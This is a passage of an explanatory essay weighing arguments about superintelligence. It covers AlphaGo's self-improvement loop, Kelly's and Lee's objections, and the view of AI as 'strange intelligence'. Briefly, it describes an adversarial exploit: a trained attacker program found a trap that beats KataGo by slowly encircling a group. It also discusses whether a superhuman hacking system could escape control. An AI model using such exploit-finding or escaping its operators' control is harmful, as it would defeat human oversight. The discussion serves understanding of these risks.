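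People may not have enough time to understand everything a machine produces, even if, as a defender of the ceiling might argue, an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time. One of the computer-checked proofs from 2026 ran to 1.2 million lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 14 months to read it. If a machine produced one such proof a day, its readers would fall further and further behind, although they could in principle understand each one.

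Jennings does not think AI is safe, and expects "familiar dysfunction operating at civilisational scale and electronic speed". If that is right, researchers can learn about the dangers by studying faults in present systems, and doing so is useful whichever word we use.

### How AlphaGo went beyond what people knew

Speed and numbers don't explain how a system that starts with human knowledge could get beyond it. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes one way, using psychologists' distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. In the paper, a machine's crystallised intelligence is how well it does with very little computation, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is how much better it does when it uses all the computation available to think the problem through. If the system stores new knowledge that its thinking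 produces, it starts the next round of thinking with more knowledge.

His main example is AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind built in the 2010s. In outline, it and its successors worked like this:

1. Engineers trained one network on records of expert human games, so that it could suggest plausible moves at a glance. Another network learned to estimate who was winning.
2. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the networks to decide which were worth examining.
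3. The program played a great many games against itself.
4. The engineers used these games to train better networks, which made the next round of search better too.

The search balances what the network already suggests against what the program has found out. In simplified form, it next examines the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of that move so far, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *P* is the probability that the network initially gave the move. *N* is the number of times the program has examined any move in this position, and *n* is the number of times it has examined that move.

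Suppose the program has examined an obvious move 90 times and an odd-looking one 10 times, so √*N* is 10. The obvious move has a *P* of 0.8 and an average result of 0.50, which gives 0.50 + 8/91 ≈ 0.59. The odd move has a *P* of only 0.1 but an average result of 0.55, which gives 0.55 + 1/11 ≈ 0.64. The program therefore examines the odd move again. If that move keeps doing well, the program will play it, and later training can raise *P* for similar moves, so the network can suggest them without the search that was first needed to find them.

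The 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games at all. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured its strength by Elo rating, which predicts that a player rated *d* points below an opponent will score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

per game. With search, the program was rated 5,185. The network alone was rated 3,055, which implies that it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Thinking therefore made an enormous difference. But even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. Much of what had once required search was now stored in the network.

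Storing moves is not thinking, but AlphaGo became superhuman by thinking, storing the results and thinking again, which is a problem for critics who treat knowledge and thinking as rivals. It started from human games but did not stay at the human level. A better question for critics is whether this works outside games. A game of Go takes very little computation to play and always has a clear result. In March 2025 Cotton-Barratt judged that language models were only on the verge of completing this loop of thinking and storing results, because most subjects offer less clear feedback and far more possibilities to search. In mathematics, where computers can check proofs, models also went beyond what people knew in 2026.

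Cotton-Barratt also imagines two extreme systems. One reasons only a little better than the models of early 2025, but knows everything our civilisation would discover in the next few hundred years. The other reasons like someone with an IQ of 300, but knows only what people knew in the year 600. If we wanted a cure for cancer this week, we should ask the first. It would outperform every living scientist, even if a critic called it a mere library. But no one could build it by copying out what people have written, because a person or machine would first have to make those discoveries.

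### Is thinking overrated?

LeCun thinks that people who expect superintelligence from language models overrate knowledge, while other critics say that believers in superintelligence overrate thinking. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and experiments on living things can take years. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to test them against reality.

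Simple arithmetic supports him. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and a machine thinks *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would reduce the thinking to about two days, but the project would still take five years.

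However, this assumes that a better thinker needs just as many experiments. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament, and someone who could predict which ones would burn out would have tried far fewer. If the machine also needed only a tenth of the experiments, the ten-year project would take about six months. How far thinking can replace experiments depends on the subject. Engineers know enough physics to design a bridge without building trial bridges, but doctors still have to give a new drug to people to find out its side effects.

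In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes putting a similar objection to Bostrom. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose structures that would work even if some measurements were slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place. Lee was not convinced, and quoted Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If those percentages were right and the amount of perspiration were fixed, even infinitely fast thinking would speed up invention by only about 1%. But the amount is not fixed, because it includes testing ideas that turn out to be bad.

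Kelly shows that a superintelligence could not solve every problem at once, but it might still outperform people, who also have to wait for their experiments. This delay matters least when the work is done on computers, as in much AI research, though training a large model can still take months.

In the first of two further arguments, Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. Lee therefore expected AI to level off near the human level on many tasks. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence from ever more text, but it doesn't apply to a system that can add to what people know.

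Lee also points out that companies can use computing power for anything, while knowledge of French literature will not help anyone design a rocket. Much of the most valuable knowledge is private, in the heads and databases of people who would not share it with a hostile machine. So he expects many AI systems with different strengths, none of which could take over the world. One model can easily learn about both French literature and rockets, but his point about private knowledge is serious. A machine would have to buy such knowledge, steal it or rediscover it. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but he disputes the claim about control. His answer assumes that each company can control its own systems.

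LeCun's complaint, that people expect a collection of facts to think, can be right about someone who is dazzled by a model's exam results. Kelly's complaint, that people forget thinkers need facts, can be right about someone who imagines that a brilliant machine could cure cancer overnight. But nobody could fairly make both complaints about the same person.

### Savants and strange intelligence

Kelly also says that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, develops a similar idea, starting from Susan Schneider's notion of a savant system, which is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider's example is chatbots, which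 have already overtaken us in many ways. To match a normal human, developers would have to make them worse at some tasks as well as better at others. She warns that we may be caught off guard if we wait for a machine just like us before we take superintelligence seriously.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can rank such systems without being arbitrary. Nothing about the systems determines how much weight each ability should get, yet the weights can change the ranking. Suppose one system scores 95 for mathematics and 40 for everyday judgement, while another scores 60 and 70. If both abilities count equally, the first system leads by 67.5 to 65. If everyday judgement counts twice as much, the second leads by about 67 to 58.

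This is a strong objection to graphs on which machine intelligence rises past "mouse" and "human" to "Einstein". It is much weaker against Bostrom's definition. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and Bostrom's superintelligence beats people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that such a machine is possible but think one with uneven abilities is much more likely.

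Some writers call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI works so differently from us that we should expect it to make different mistakes. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, but an image-recognition program gives it a completely wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This weakens some critics' conclusion that the program never had the concept of what the photograph shows. People also fall for optical illusions, and we don't take that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

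The Go program KataGo is an even clearer example. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned largely by playing itself, and it is stronger than any human champion. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 games out of 15 by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones, which a fairly good human player would have noticed. Other researchers had found the trick by training a second program to look for weaknesses. Losing this way does not show that KataGo plays badly, but it does show that a program can beat champions and still miss an obvious trap.

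Strange intelligence makes some parts of the standard argument weaker and others stronger. A savant with serious blind spots may be easier to stop, if people can find them in time. But Good's argument only needs a machine to be better than people at designing machines, not at everything. Similarly, a machine might be hard to control because it was superhuman at breaking into computers, even if it was bad at folding laundry.

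### From one machine to all machines

Critics also sometimes generalize too far, from a fault in today's models to every system of that kind, and then to all machines. Even the first step needs more evidence than a single failure. After Pelrine's victories at Go, researchers tried to fix the weakness by training Go programs against such attacks, and even by using a different kind of network. Each time, a newly trained attacker found a way to win. These results suggest that the fault goes deeper than one program's training, which a single defeat could not have shown. They still do not show that every possible Go program must have such a fault.

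To rule something out for all machines, a critic needs a reason that applies to all machines. Centuries of failed attempts to build a perpetual-motion machine left open the possibility that a cleverer inventor might succeed. The law of conservation of energy ruled that out. Searle's argument applies to every program, but it doesn't limit how well a program can perform.

Kelly also argues that a system made of silicon could not think just like a brain in real time, because the material affects which kinds of thinking are fast. That would make machine thinking different from ours, but not necessarily worse. He further argues that intelligence must have a limit, because no physical quantity is infinite, and that humans may already be at or near it. But the limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is a limit but is about 24 million times the speed of the fastest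 sprinter. Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. METR's time horizons have since provided some, at least for software tasks. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero.

LeCun mostly avoids this mistake, because he expects superintelligence to come from systems with a different design. Lee avoids it too, and says humans have no "special sauce" that machines could never reproduce. Humans lack many of the faults critics find in language models, such as needing so much text or failing to learn from last week's experience. Brains are physical systems, so these faults can't be limits on every physical system. Someone who thinks they are limits on every computer has to explain what a brain does that no computer could.
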